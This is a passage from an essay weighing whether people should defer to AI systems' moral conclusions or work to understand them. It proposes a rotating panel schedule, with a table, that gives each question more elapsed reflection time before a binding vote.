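Some people will think this effort is unnecessary. If people have good grounds to trust an AI system's moral conclusions, they could act on them now instead of spending weeks trying to understand them. Passengers can fly safely without understanding aerodynamics, and Eleanor did well to believe her reliable friend about meat. This argument is strongest in an emergency, when waiting to understand would mean letting someone come to harm.

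People need grounds for trusting a system's moral answers. An airline has a record of millions of completed flights, but no one can count how many disputed moral questions a system has answered correctly. People could test it on cases they are sure about, such as slavery, and look for contradictions in its answers. They could also ask several independently built systems. Agreement among them would be some evidence that they were right, though weaker evidence if the systems had learned from much the same text. None of these tests covers the questions people most want help with, the ones they can't answer themselves.

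Even someone who defers to a trustworthy system has to notice that a new case raises a moral question before she can ask about it. A manager who has accepted "don't discriminate" on the system's word may never think to ask about a shift pattern that drives out single parents. Trattner makes a similar point about evidence, that people have to recognise without prompting when a rule applies.

Deference also doesn't work for anyone who wants to be an author of the conclusion. She can publish an answer she doesn't understand, but she can't explain why she chose it. Authorship may also affect what people do. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people either wrote three goals for themselves or received goals written by AI. Among the 332 who returned two weeks later, those who wrote their own goals had acted on an average of 1.95 of them, compared with 1.43 for the others. A personal goal is not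 a moral rule, and people obey many laws they didn't help write, but the result gives some reason to expect people to neglect duties that a machine has worked out for them.

A different objection concerns legitimacy. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) discuss systems that summarise what thousands of citizens think and look for common ground. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews a single voter and then decides who will govern. Revel and Pénigaud argue that no such calculation could find the public's real will, because no single collective will exists apart from the procedures people use to form one. They would use AI summaries to guide debate, but not to make binding decisions.

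A defender of deference could reply that this is about what the public wants, and the question was what is right. If children have a duty to care for their parents, they have it regardless of how citizens vote. That is a fair reply, but being right doesn't give anyone the authority to force a conclusion on people who can't see the reasons for it, just as being right about meat wouldn't entitle Eleanor's friend to empty her fridge.

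If legitimacy required every citizen to understand every decision, no parliament could pass a tax law. For ordinary laws, it is enough that some accountable people understand the reasons and that others can question them, because voters can undo the result. An irreversible decision needs much wider understanding beforehand, and trust in the system is a poor substitute for that understanding.

### A schedule with gaps in it

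AI could work continuously while people came and went. Suppose a panel is considering three questions: whether some AI systems deserve rights, what grown children owe their parents, and who may own distant star systems. Each question needs 336 hours of the members' time, or six weeks at eight hours a day. The panel could finish one question before starting the next, or switch questions every week.

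| | One question after another | A different question each week |
|---|---|---|
| Working time per question | 336 hours | 336 hours |
| Weeks spent on the first question | 1 to 6 | 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 |
| Elapsed time per question | 6 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Nights per question | 42 | 112 |
| First question finished | Week 6 | Week 16 |
| All three finished | Week 18 | Week 18 |

Rotating among three questions gives each one more than twice the elapsed time without lengthening the programme. Members spend two weeks away from each question before returning to it, long enough for some wrong ideas to fade and for remembering to take effort. Working on the other two questions would keep them from going over the same arguments during sessions, though they could still do so in their own time.

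Members would begin each week by writing down their answer and reasons from memory, before opening anything the AI had produced while they were away. They would have to think for themselves and recall what they had learned, and their notes would record whether their judgement had changed. They would then read the strongest new objections, accounts from people living with the problem, and replies to questions they had asked three weeks earlier. At the end of the week they would say which changes in the facts would reverse their view, and vote privately. In week 10, twenty newcomers could study the first question without seeing the panel's draft, to check whether the existing members had become stuck.

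Members would vote on all three questions again six weeks after the last session, and only that vote would be binding. If a decision were needed sooner, a government could pass a temporary measure that ended automatically after a year. It might, for example, ban the deletion of certain AI systems without granting them rights. Irreversible steps, such as handing out star systems, would wait for the final vote and probably for several later panels.

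The first drawback is delay. The panel would finish its first question ten weeks later than if it had taken the questions in turn, and the wait before the binding vote would add more. If technology were moving at ten times its usual pace, those ten weeks would bring nearly two years' worth of ordinary change, and the panel might return to find that its question was out of date. A rival country or company that didn't pause could settle the matter first.

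Some members would drop out. In the healthcare trial by Carman and colleagues, fewer recruits took part in the formats with gaps between sessions. Eighteen weeks would be especially hard for people who look after others. Campaigners would have longer to find the members and lobby them. Temporary measures can also become permanent in practice once firms have built their businesses around them.

Another problem is that the AI works continuously, so members would come back every three weeks to far more material than they could read. Two systems from different developers could each choose half of what members read, and members could inspect a random sample of what the systems had left out. That would reduce but not eliminate the systems' control over the agenda.

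Waiting also harms some much more than others. If certain AI systems can suffer, people will go on mistreating them during every extra week of reflection, and those systems have no seat on the panel. People who profit from the present arrangement would have reason to praise careful thought and ask for more time. The panel should therefore fix the date of its final vote before it begins, and postpone it only if its members can name the new fact they are waiting for.
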